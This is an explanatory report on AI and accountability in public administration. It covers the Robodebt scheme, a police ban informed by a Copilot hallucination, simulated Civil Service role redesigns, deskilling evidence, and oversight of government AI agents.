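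- There must be clear and fair lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. The accountable person needs both some discretion and something to lose, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone has only something to lose.
- People must be able to verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate where they use them.
- AI must not undermine a bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to provide long-term stability. Stability depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, since some of them will question a bad instruction.

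The condition about fair lines of accountability also matters in practice. Schmitz and Bryson describe a traditional bargain in which officials give up some discretion in return for job security and less personal blame. If officials sign whatever the AI prepared and take full blame for it, they give up that discretion but are not protected from blame in return.

Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Schmitz and Bryson believe it is always feasible as long as people can read the laws that go into a bureaucracy and the decisions that come out. Their example is a system that highlights disputed points in two documents. A person can check whether those points are right but, as with an AI summary, can find what the system missed only by reading both documents. The paper makes a convincing case that an office can keep humans accountable for AI, but because it is conceptual, it cannot show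 whether offices will pay for the necessary checking.

### What happened in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated simple rules and used no AI, so any loss of accountability there cannot be blamed on machine learning. The scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

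The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that the system divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the year's 26 fortnights, then compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. This works only for people with a steady income. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first ten fortnights of the year, lost their job, and correctly reported no earnings during the next 16 fortnights on benefits. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$8,000.

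Before Robodebt, the welfare agency Centrelink helped obtain payslips or bank statements by using its legal powers. The scheme gave this task to recipients, who sometimes had to find evidence of pay from years before. If they could not, the system applied the average automatically and the agency raised a debt. Officials therefore no longer did the preparatory task most likely to reveal that the average was wrong.

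Many people knew of the problems or had the chance to find out.

| When | Who knew or asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2015 | Social Services officials told the Department of Human Services that the plan might need a change in the law. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this. | The proposal to Cabinet did not disclose the planned use of averaging. |
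| By the end of 2016 | The public, through heavy criticism | The scheme continued. |
| 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. | A senior official misled the Ombudsman. |
| 2018 | The head of Human Services raised concerns about legality with the department's chief lawyer. | The scheme ran until November 2019. |

The account of the 2015 events comes from the legal magazine LSJ, and the account of the later ones comes from APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) and the *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* from Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Tribunals also rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. Like the tribunal in the invented PIP claim, these tribunals could correct a person's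 debt while leaving its cause in place.

### Who paid for Robodebt

The institution was eventually held to account through a 2019 Federal Court ruling that the scheme was unlawful and a settlement of A$1.2 billion. Identifying the individuals responsible took much longer. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. The largest group, 42 breaches, were failures of care and diligence.

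Only four of the 12 received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. The others had left, and nobody had the legal power to sanction them. They included two former heads of department, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who together committed 25 breaches, according to the welfare group ACOSS. In several cases that the commission did not identify, the recommended sanction might well have been dismissal if the person had still worked there.

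The anti-corruption findings came in March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended. NACC (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It found that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* describes the four as cleared of wrongdoing, but this is inaccurate for Campbell, who had breached the code of conduct. SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that her breaches included failing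 to ensure that the department sought legal advice.

Thompson's account fits Robodebt best. The Australian Public Service Commission concluded that no one person was accountable for the whole scheme, and that many individual failings had added up. Roughly as Thompson recommended, it examined what each person did and did not accept a heavy workload as an excuse. In its words, "Delegating functions is not the same as delegating accountability." The inquiries show that individual responsibility can be traced, but this took years, public hearings and powers that an ordinary complaint about a benefit decision would never get.

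Elish's prediction fits less well. Very senior officials tried to blame their junior staff, among others, but the commission rejected this. Most of the harm fell on recipients, who were outside the organisation. They had to disprove a calculation they had no part in, and the scheme treated them as debtors if they failed. There is also little sign of an ethics sink, despite the scheme's nickname, since officials blamed one another far more than they blamed the computer.

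Of Schmitz and Bryson's conditions, Robodebt most plainly broke the one about verification. A payslip could have shown whether an average was right, but the scheme took away the officials' task of getting payslips. The scheme also failed to carry out the law. Lines of accountability existed throughout but did not stop it. The government was responsible for Robodebt from the first day, and the scheme still ran for more than four years, which is a problem for the view that institutional responsibility is enough.

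### A football match that never took place

In a case involving West Midlands Police in England, the false information did come from AI. In October 2025, a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided to bar supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The police had recommended the ban, and their written evidence mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. An officer or staff member told inspectors that this came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", according to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary.

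The invented match did not cause the original ban, which the group decided on 16 October. The match appeared in a police report for a meeting on 24 October, at which the group considered the question afresh. But AI may have had some influence earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. Both inquiries blamed confirmation bias. Copilot seems to have given officers false support for a view of the fans they already held.

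Anyone could have checked the West Ham match against a fixture list. The force also had an intelligence unit to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the report had bypassed it. He also found that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The advisory group was not much of a check either. The committee thought the group had accepted the police's recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

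The chief constable, Craig Guildford, then had to explain the false match to MPs without knowing where it had come from. On 1 December he told them it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Colleagues had by then disclosed the use of Copilot within the force, but nobody had told him. He corrected his evidence six days later. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised him for not finding out.

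| Who | Part in the events | Consequences by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member | Allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings | Under investigation for possible gross misconduct |
| Senior officer who led work on the report | Allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate | Under investigation for possible gross misconduct |
| Two other senior officers | Allegedly lacked balance; one oversaw the operation and the other had oversight of the report | Under investigation for possible misconduct |
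| Chief constable | May have had oversight of the report; gave MPs wrong information | Left his post; under investigation for possible gross misconduct |
| City council | Formally responsible for the ban | Criticism from MPs of its advisory group; commissioned a review of the group's procedures |

The allegations come from an August 2026 update by the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which has not reached any conclusions and stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow. The home secretary had already said on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, as UnHerd (2026) reported, and he stepped down that month. He received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

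So far, the consequences have reached both the top and the bottom of the force, which is not what the crumple zone account predicts. The staff member is also an imperfect example of Elish's blameless operator. If the allegations are correct, this person chose the searches and could have checked the results. The example would fit better if the force had supplied Copilot for the work and set a deadline that left no time for checking. There is also little of a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because Copilot was well known by 2025 to produce false information, even though nobody could have predicted that it would produce this particular match.

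The case exposes a weakness in Schmitz and Bryson's framework, which is mainly advice to institutions that decide to introduce AI. Evidence the MPs saw suggests nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, so the force had no occasion to ask whether its lines of accountability were clear or how anyone would verify the output. The same could happen wherever staff start using AI before their employer adopts it. In October 2026, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* reported that the IOPC was investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire over alleged use of Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases.

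In its full report, the inspectorate recommends that chief constables set strong quality checks on intelligence work that uses AI. It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). If the 24 October report had included such a declaration, the chief constable would have known about the AI use before he faced MPs. But declarations depend on staff admitting that they used AI, and West Midlands Police has since barred it from similar intelligence work, so anyone who still uses it has a reason not to say so.

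## How public-sector roles change when tasks move to AI

An official has to check what an AI system produces and answer for it, which takes up part of their week. The rest of the role depends on how long the checking takes and what fills any hours left over. Few researchers have observed such changes in government offices, so the most detailed picture comes from simulations that Ledingham and colleagues ran on their Civil Service job adverts.

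### One human resources post, before and after

One of the adverts is for a Senior Executive Officer, a middle-management grade, in a team that analyses data about a department's staff. The advert lists six tasks. The largest is producing regular reports on matters such as pay, recruitment and absence, which takes an estimated 11.25 hours of a 37-hour week. The other five involve dealing with stakeholders, customers and senior leaders, and designing automated tools.

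The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to replace any task that AI can now do, then fill the freed time. It filled the time once with no guidance and once with an instruction to add only work that AI could not already do well. In a separate exercise, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, redesigned the whole team.

| Hours per week | Original | Role redesign, no guidance | Role redesign, with guidance | Team redesign |
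|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing reports | 11.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewing AI reports | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Other added work | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| The five other tasks | 25.75 | 25.75 | 25.75 | 25.75 |
| Exposure of the role (one model's scores) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Without guidance, the added work included a weekly audit of data quality and a plan for the team's data products. With guidance, it shifted towards meeting senior leaders and coaching colleagues. In the team version, the official would also sign off sensitive figures on diversity and pay, and explain oddities that the data does not account for. Reviewing the AI-written reports and answering for them in these ways would take seven hours a week, replacing the 11 hours the official spends writing reports.

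Nobody measured how long the review takes. The 3.6-hour figure comes from the model ranking it as the fifth most time-consuming of the six tasks. But a reviewer may have to go back to the original data to find out, for example, that an apparent rise in resignations came from a data-loading error. If that took 11 hours a week, the change would free no time.

### Ten thousand redesigned roles

The researchers repeated the role exercise on 10,000 "augmentation" roles, which have high average exposure but also some tasks that AI can do much less of. The model changed at least one task in 96% of these roles, though it replaced only 12% of all their tasks. Of the replacement tasks, 66% explicitly involve reviewing, validating or checking AI output.

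| Share of working time | Before | After, no guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 30.0% | 24.6% |
| Assurance (checking and quality control) | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Analysis and reporting | 13.8% | 13.5% |
| Stakeholder engagement | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Casework | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| People management | 2.5% | 2.6% |

In a 37-hour week, time spent on assurance would rise from about 3.2 hours to 5.4. Time spent with other people would hardly change, although ministers often promise that AI will free officials for this work.

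One reason is that the changes free little time. In 48% of the roles where the model replaced a task, it estimated that the new task would take at least as long as the old one. In the others, the change would free an estimated average of 2.7 hours a week, which the model filled mostly with routine reporting and monitoring, such as keeping trackers and writing weekly summaries. AI could do more of this added work than of the tasks the official had kept (average exposure of 0.55 against 0.41), so an office that followed these proposals might automate some reporting and then assign the same official more of it.

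Guidance improved the added work by raising the share that involved direct contact, such as coaching or helping people who attend court, from 23% to 44%. But the added work takes up only about 3% of total working time, so the roles as a whole changed very little.

These are a language model's proposals, and no manager or postholder has tested them. The results also depend on which model does the redesigning. In a pilot on 100 adverts, Sonnet's replacement tasks were clearly less exposed to AI than the tasks they replaced, while GPT-OSS-120B's were almost as exposed as the ones they replaced. Wording may also affect the results, because a task described as "reviewing" tends to get a lower exposure score even if the person does much the same work as before.

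### Teams that lose a post

In the team exercise, each of 80 teams had to lose one post. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the post, removed tasks that AI could take over, regrouped the remaining work into roles and filled the spare time.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior posts | 264 | 228 | −13.6% |
| Middle-grade posts | 718 | 670 | −6.7% |
| Senior posts | 274 | 278 | +1.5% |
| All posts | 1,256 | 1,176 | −6.4% |
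| Distinct roles | 603 | 496 | −17.7% |

The number of roles fell much faster than the number of posts because the model merged roles in 66 of the teams. It never chose a senior role to lose a post, although 54 teams had one. Its most common reasons for choosing a role were that the role lacked accountability or decision-making authority, or that its duties overlapped with colleagues' duties. The small rise in senior posts comes from one very large team, where the model upgraded some middle-grade posts.

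In this simulation, being accountable for a decision protects an official's post, but preparing material for the accountable official does not. Gans's model of task bundling predicts much the same result.

The model filled 92% of the spare hours in the new roles. Of the proposed additions, 39% involved verifying AI output or handling cases the AI could not. The verification tasks had exposure scores of around 0.5, so AI might later take over part of the checking too.

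The team results are also untested proposals, from a single run for each team. They are based on the assumption that someone who takes on part of a colleague's role does it equally well, with no extra effort to coordinate. The researchers reconstructed the teams from several years of job adverts, so some roles may only seem to overlap because their adverts came from the same template. The researchers also set the number of posts to remove, so the 6.4% is not a forecast.

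### Recruitment since ChatGPT

Hiring data are a record of what departments did, not a model's estimate. Ledingham and colleagues grouped posts into 949 occupations, each a combination of department, profession and grade. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI from adverts published before the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and counted the posts advertised in it each month until March 2026. They compared each occupation with its own past and allowed for changes that affected the whole Civil Service.

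In the second year after ChatGPT's release, fewer jobs were advertised in occupations more exposed to AI. For an occupation that typically had three postings a month, exposure one standard deviation higher (about five percentage points) was associated with 10.4% fewer postings. The relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in the first year, but it persisted in the third and fourth.

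This does not show that AI caused the fall. The study had no data on which offices were using AI, and recruitment to the more exposed occupations had already begun to weaken in the year before ChatGPT came out. Budget cuts to office functions rather than frontline services could produce a similar pattern. A check against actual staff numbers gave a result in the same direction that was not statistically significant, though it used only six years of data.

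If AI does explain part of the fall, its effect is hard to see from inside an office, because nobody there loses a job. The people affected are those who would have applied for jobs that are never advertised.

### What staff report

Most officials have not yet noticed a large change in their work. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) reports that only about 26% of respondents to the latest Civil Service People Survey, run in September and October 2025 (UK government, *People survey results 2025*, 2026), said AI saves them more than an hour a week. The Copilot trial reported an average saving of more than two hours a week, but it covered people who had been given the tool, whereas the survey covers everyone, including staff whose work offers little use for it. Departments with many frontline staff reported the smallest savings. For instance, a work coach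 with back-to-back appointments in a job centre has few tasks to hand over.

Expectations are much higher, with 71% of staff expecting AI to change their job significantly within five years.

Otto and Donaghy (2026), in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA union in August and September 2025. Nearly two-thirds had used AI at work. But nine-tenths of those who had come across it described only basic, personal uses, and only 18% of respondents had introduced an AI tool that their colleagues then used. At that stage, AI had changed how people did some tasks but not which tasks their roles included.

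Some people had taken on checking work that was in nobody's job description. Of the 1,087 people who explained their concerns about AI, only 3%, or about 33 people, described something that had already gone wrong, and most of these cases involved mistakes that nobody had checked for. One respondent had to send back AI-generated work that its author had clearly not read in full. A survey that measures only people's own savings would count the time the author saved but miss the time the respondent lost.

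The survey is a poor guide to junior jobs. The union represents managers and professionals, and no respondent with a recorded grade worked in the clerical and junior executive grades that lost the largest share of posts in the team simulation.

Larger changes are more likely where an office builds a tool around one task. Probation officers used to take notes by hand while they talked to the people they supervise. Bowie reports that a transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, summarised more than 150,000 of these meetings between October 2025 and February 2026 and saved over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes per meeting. Officers still hold the meetings and can pay more attention to the person they are talking to, so the core of their role stays the same. The figures do not show whether this saving accounts for time spent correcting the summaries, or how officers used the time saved.

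AI can also create work for officials. DWP uses a tool called Whitemail to scan thousands of incoming letters for signs that someone may be at risk of harm, and a person then has to respond to the letters it flags. Members of the public have AI too, and a senior official who spoke to Bowie under the name David Black expects private companies to help people claim every benefit they are entitled to and challenge decisions they might once have accepted. Officials could then spend the time AI saves on each case handling more cases.

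### Trade advisers at the Department for Business and Trade

Whole posts are disappearing at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), whose international trade advisers help small and medium-sized firms to export. The "Future DBT" plan was to cut staff from 8,000 to 6,500, with 900 of the cuts in the UK and 600 overseas (Dunton, 2025, *DBT’s plans for 1,500 job cuts and office closures dubbed ‘irrational’*). The planned cut was much deeper in the Business Group, which the PCS union describes as responsible for export support, at 38% by March 2026 (Bectu, 2025, *Prospect and FDA raise concerns over job cuts*). PCS expected significant compulsory redundancies.

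Newman (2026), in *Technology cannot replace trust*, writes that the restructure of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST, formerly DBT) will leave only a "skeleton staff" of advisers for England. Newman adds that the department presents the restructure as part of a move to digital and AI-enabled services. Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *DBT changes to DBIST and reducing numbers* describes the same shift.

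The order of events suggests that AI was more a way to cope with a smaller budget than the reason for cutting advisers. Unions were objecting to the cuts by September 2025, and Dunton described the plan in the context of the tighter budgets that followed that year's Spending Review. According to *Whitehall's AI playbook* (Ingham, 2026), the department did not launch its Ask DBT tool and specialist AI training for staff until July 2026. It therefore could not have learned from using Ask DBT that it needed fewer advisers, though it may have been counting on other digital services.

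AI can do some of a trade adviser's tasks much better than others. A chatbot could explain a customs rule or list the documents an exporter needs. Newman, a former trade adviser, says the support relied on experience, judgement, trust and an understanding of what made each business different. If so, the role is a strong bundle, meaning its tasks are hard to separate, and removing the post takes away the advice as well as the help with paperwork. Newman now represents the affected staff as an official of the FDA union and gives no figures on how the advice affected exports, so the value of what firms are losing is uncertain. The department could estimate it by comparing similar firms with and without an adviser.

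Otto and Donaghy warn against cutting staff before new systems are stable. They argue that productivity usually dips while an organisation changes its systems, and that staff covering for departed colleagues have no time to redesign anything. They recommend spending more at first and cutting costs later, which is hard for a department whose budget is already falling. The FDA supported their report, though the report was editorially independent.

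### How officials learn to check

A caseworker who has only read AI summaries may not notice what a summary leaves out, and an adviser who has only edited AI drafts of ministerial briefs may have the same problem. An office that gives AI the reading that junior staff would otherwise do could therefore run short of competent reviewers once its current ones leave.

The team simulation shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. The 80 teams began with 96 junior posts for every 100 senior ones and ended with 82. Each cut may look sensible on its own. An office pays to train a junior official, but another department may benefit if that person moves. Offices acting separately could therefore train fewer people than the Civil Service needs.

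Evidence from medicine suggests that even experienced people can lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that used AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of cases before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall.

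Other evidence suggests that AI can help beginners. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI tool. With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. Agents who had used the tool also kept some of their improvement during outages, which suggests they had learned from it.

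The effect of AI on learning seems to depend on how it helps. Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students one of two chatbots while they practised mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam that nobody could use a chatbot for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

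The support agents were still talking to customers and could see whether a suggestion worked, whereas the students with the ordinary chatbot could copy the answer. A tool that gives a junior official a finished summary or letter seems closer to the ordinary chatbot, so the risk to training should be taken seriously. But none of these studies followed public officials, and none lasted long enough to show whether people who trained with AI become worse reviewers. In the FDA survey, one manager feared that AI would "take away opportunities to upskill junior colleagues", but this is a prediction rather than a measured loss.

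Offices can keep some of the training without giving up AI. They could have new staff summarise a file themselves before seeing the AI's version, or do a share of cases by hand. In the earlier example of summarising medical letters, delegation saved £17 per summary when a missed error cost £400. An official who did 100 of 1,000 summaries by hand would give up £1,700 of savings. The AI would make serious errors in about 45 of the other 900, so the practice would pay for itself if it helped the official catch five more of them. Nobody knows whether 100 files are enough practice, but an office could test this by planting errors in a sample of summaries and comparing how many officials catch with and without the practice.

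Otto and Donaghy recommend preserving "analogue" skills through frontline secondments and apprenticeship-style learning. They also suggest that staff spend at least 2.5% of their time on training courses, or about 55 minutes of a 37-hour week. The Civil Service would first have to decide which skills to protect. In July 2026, Heloise Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government think tank, told Bowie that a workforce plan that would settle this was still to come.

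### Grades, pay and discretion

Civil Service grades reflect responsibility, which can rise or fall when an official moves from writing to reviewing. A reviewer who is accountable for more output, and has to know enough to reject it, has a case for a higher grade. If the reviewer only confirms that a letter has the right name and date, an employer could argue for a lower one. A real department would also have to decide how to grade merged roles, such as the 39 new roles in the team simulation that combined work from different grades.

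*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that automation tends to raise wages in an occupation when it removes the less expert tasks, because fewer people can do what remains. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall. In the simulated roles, about half the tasks the model removed were administration, but 29% were analysis and reporting, which often need more expertise. The theory therefore suggests that pay will rise for some posts and fall for others, though public-sector pay scales may delay both effects.

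Only 11% of managers in the FDA survey agreed that the Civil Service appropriately rewards and recognises technology and AI skills. Otto and Donaghy describe a habit of promoting people to make up for poor pay rises within their grade. A department that moves its reviewers up a grade might therefore be recognising harder work, or it might be making up for poor pay rises in their old grade.

Officials can lose discretion even if their job grade stays the same. An official who reviews an AI's report instead of writing it starts from choices already made by the AI or set in its instructions, including what the report is about. A badly designed review job could leave an official with as little say as the Dutch student grant officials had by the early 1980s. The redesigned human resources post partly avoids this, because the official also explains the findings to senior leaders and decides which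 results need investigating.

Less discretion may also make work less satisfying. The sociologist Robert Karasek argued in 1979 that jobs cause the most strain when they combine heavy demands with little freedom to decide how to meet them. A reviewer who has a high target and can only approve or reject each case would have such a job.

In the FDA survey, 46% of managers thought that AI would improve their job satisfaction and 26% disagreed. One respondent, however, said their department wanted AI to replace the work in which people "add meaning and judgement", and that this "makes jobs boring". The overall result probably reflects how these managers use AI, which is mostly for a few basic tasks, so it is weak evidence of how a junior official would feel after a year of spending all day checking letters written by AI. Such jobs would be unusual if offices followed the simulation, in which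 assurance took up only 14.5% of working time after the redesign.

### Posts created to run or supervise AI

The government is also creating new posts. By March 2026, according to Otto and Donaghy, it had appointed an AI lead for each of its "missions", its main policy goals at the time, and set up a Public Sector AI Adoption Unit to help departments develop and spread tools. The Government Digital Service was training "AI champions" to help colleagues use AI. The government wants one in ten civil servants to be in technical roles by 2030, or about 56,000 people at the Civil Service's current size.

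Most of these posts exist to get more people using AI. The main exception on Otto and Donaghy's list is a specialist assurance team that tests AI systems before release. This testing can't catch faults that appear later, for example when a supplier updates its model, so somebody also has to monitor each tool in use. At the Home Office, the specialists who did this checked only a small share of live asylum summaries.

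Government Communications organised the work differently for its Assist tool. Dunlop told Bowie that Assist succeeded because an existing team with a mix of skills built it for their own profession, made training compulsory and paid attention to the mistakes people make with a new tool. The team therefore knew the work that the software was meant to help with.

The need for casework experience limits how quickly departments can fill supervisory posts. Someone who tests AI summaries of asylum claims needs to know which facts can decide a claim, and people mostly learn that by deciding claims. Each experienced caseworker who moves into testing leaves one fewer to handle difficult cases and train new staff.

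## AI agents that carry out several steps, and where to place human checks

Few experienced caseworkers are available even to test AI summaries, which involves comparing one text with one source. An AI agent needs more testing because it carries out several steps, some of which can affect people before an official opens the case.

### From one output to a course of action

An official can compare a summary with the original and then use it or reject it, but an agent's work has no single output to approve in this way. Rystrøm and colleagues describe this as a shift from individual decisions to "process-level action". To account for the result, a department has to explain everything the agent did, including which documents it asked for, whom it contacted and what it did when nobody replied.

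Small error rates also add up. Suppose an agent handles a case in 20 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 in 100 cases therefore contain at least one error. To complete 99% of cases without an error, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

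Errors are often related. For example, an agent that misreads an address will send every letter to the wrong place. With the same 99% success rate at each step, the share of error-free cases could range from 80%, if no case has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few cases. If someone found and fixed half the errors at each step, the 82% figure would rise to about 90%.

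In Demirer and colleagues' model of AI chains, a person checks the last step and runs the chain again if the result is wrong. An agent that acts on the world can't always start again, because rerunning the chain doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending a letter. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents do administrative tasks, so a department that wanted to rely on a figure like 99% would have to measure it on its own cases.

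### What governments have deployed

Governments have announced much more for agents than they have put into service.

| | In place by late 2026 | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine: Diia.AI | Income and residency certificates, traffic fines, credit reports | Services for whole life events, such as opening a business |
| Abu Dhabi: TAMM | An app for ID renewals, doctors' appointments, parking fines and much else | Conversational access to processes that cross agencies |
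| Estonia: Bürokratt | A chatbot | A version that queries databases and coordinates agencies' agents |
| UAE federal government | A strategy, a list of first services and 17 technology partners | Agents in half of sectors, services and operations by April 2028 |

Diia, Ukraine's government portal and app, introduced an AI assistant on the portal in September 2025. The first service the assistant could complete was issuing an income certificate. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the assistant, but it had issued only about 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. Most users were probably asking questions, since the assistant could give advice on more than 150 services.

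The app version, built on Google's Gemini model, followed in May as an open beta with three services (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026)). The ministry says that 3 million people used it in the first month, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* repeats that figure. The figure does not measure how often the agent got things right.

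In *From a Digital to an Agentic State*, a September 2026 column for 24 Kanal, Ukraine's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, describes one of the newer services. When a user asks for their credit history, the agent checks whether they can still get a free report this year, fills in a tax number that the state has already verified, requests the report from the credit bureau and returns it in the chat. Each step follows a fixed rule, and the user can see at once whether the right document has arrived. An agent that gathers evidence for a disputed benefit claim would be much harder to check.

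TAMM is larger, with more than 1,000 services in one app, and Abu Dhabi has set up a company to sell the platform to other governments (The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026)). *55.5 Million Digital Transactions and 4.6 Million Users for TAMM* (Bayoumi, 2026) gives official figures for January to mid-August. These figures do not separate ordinary online forms from work that an agent completed, so they do not show how much agents do.

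Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life* that TAMM sometimes renews an ID or pays a parking fine before the user asks. If that means paying without confirmation, a driver who wanted to contest the fine would find it already paid. Diia.AI avoids this problem. It notifies the driver of a fine, and the driver reviews the details and presses a button to pay, according to Komersant's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*.

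Estonia's Bürokratt started as a chatbot with hand-written rules, and developers were still adding agent functions in 2026, so it does not yet provide evidence of how such an agent performs.

The UAE's federal government has made the largest promise. In April 2026 it announced that agents would take on half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The next month the Cabinet approved a list of the first federal services to move and a training programme for 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. In late November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI. A federal AI assistant called Mira is due in March 2027, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* and related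 coverage.

Some of the strategy's targets are hard to interpret. One is to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. If 95% of outputs are already correct, accuracy cannot rise by 90%, so the target may mean 90% fewer errors. The April announcement said the government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards, but did not list accuracy among the criteria. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that ministers assessed this way will put more effort into adoption than into checking.

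Many public services are still hard for software to use, which is an obstacle for all these plans. *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) cites RADAR, a World Bank-led benchmark covering 166 countries. In every country, AI systems could describe public services better than agents could reach them, and the gap was no smaller in rich countries.

### Oversight offices that expect one approval at a time

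International guidance on AI agents in government is only beginning. Senior digital officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have set up a working group, which introduced itself in September 2026 (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, *Governing with agentic AI*). Its members come from governments with different laws and administrative traditions, but they agree that agents could be valuable and that the technology is developing faster than the safeguards for it. The group says it aims to work out what good practice looks like, so it offers agreement on the problem more than a tested method.

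The group uses an OECD definition in which agentic AI usually consists of several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods with little supervision. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. Diia.AI's credit report follows a short, fixed sequence, so it hardly fits that definition. A government could therefore claim to use "agentic AI" without having faced most of the problems the group wants to study.

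Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies to examine how ready existing offices are to oversee AI agents. Separate units in these agencies handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and some can veto a project. Project teams consult these units when something changes, such as the type of data or the stage of testing. The units generally stop monitoring a project once they have approved it.

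That arrangement suits software that stays the same between approvals. An agent acts continuously, often using several departments' databases, and no unit sees the whole process. Schmitz and colleagues recommend giving more of the oversight to the departments that use the agent, with central coordination. But their interviewees also described heavy workloads and limited digital skills in those departments. Some said they trimmed projects in advance to avoid conflict with the compliance units, which giving departments more of the oversight might reduce. The six interviewees had all taken a course on AI and cannot represent the German public service, though their account fits what happened at the Home Office, where specialists stopped testing the policy search tool after its launch.

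### Whether a human in the loop is "untenable"

A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left government without the resources for it. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas instead proposed letting agents do the work and report back, with "minimal privileges" and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. Rojas would allow this only in an agency that manages risk well, has analysed its networks and has a protected zone between them and the outside.

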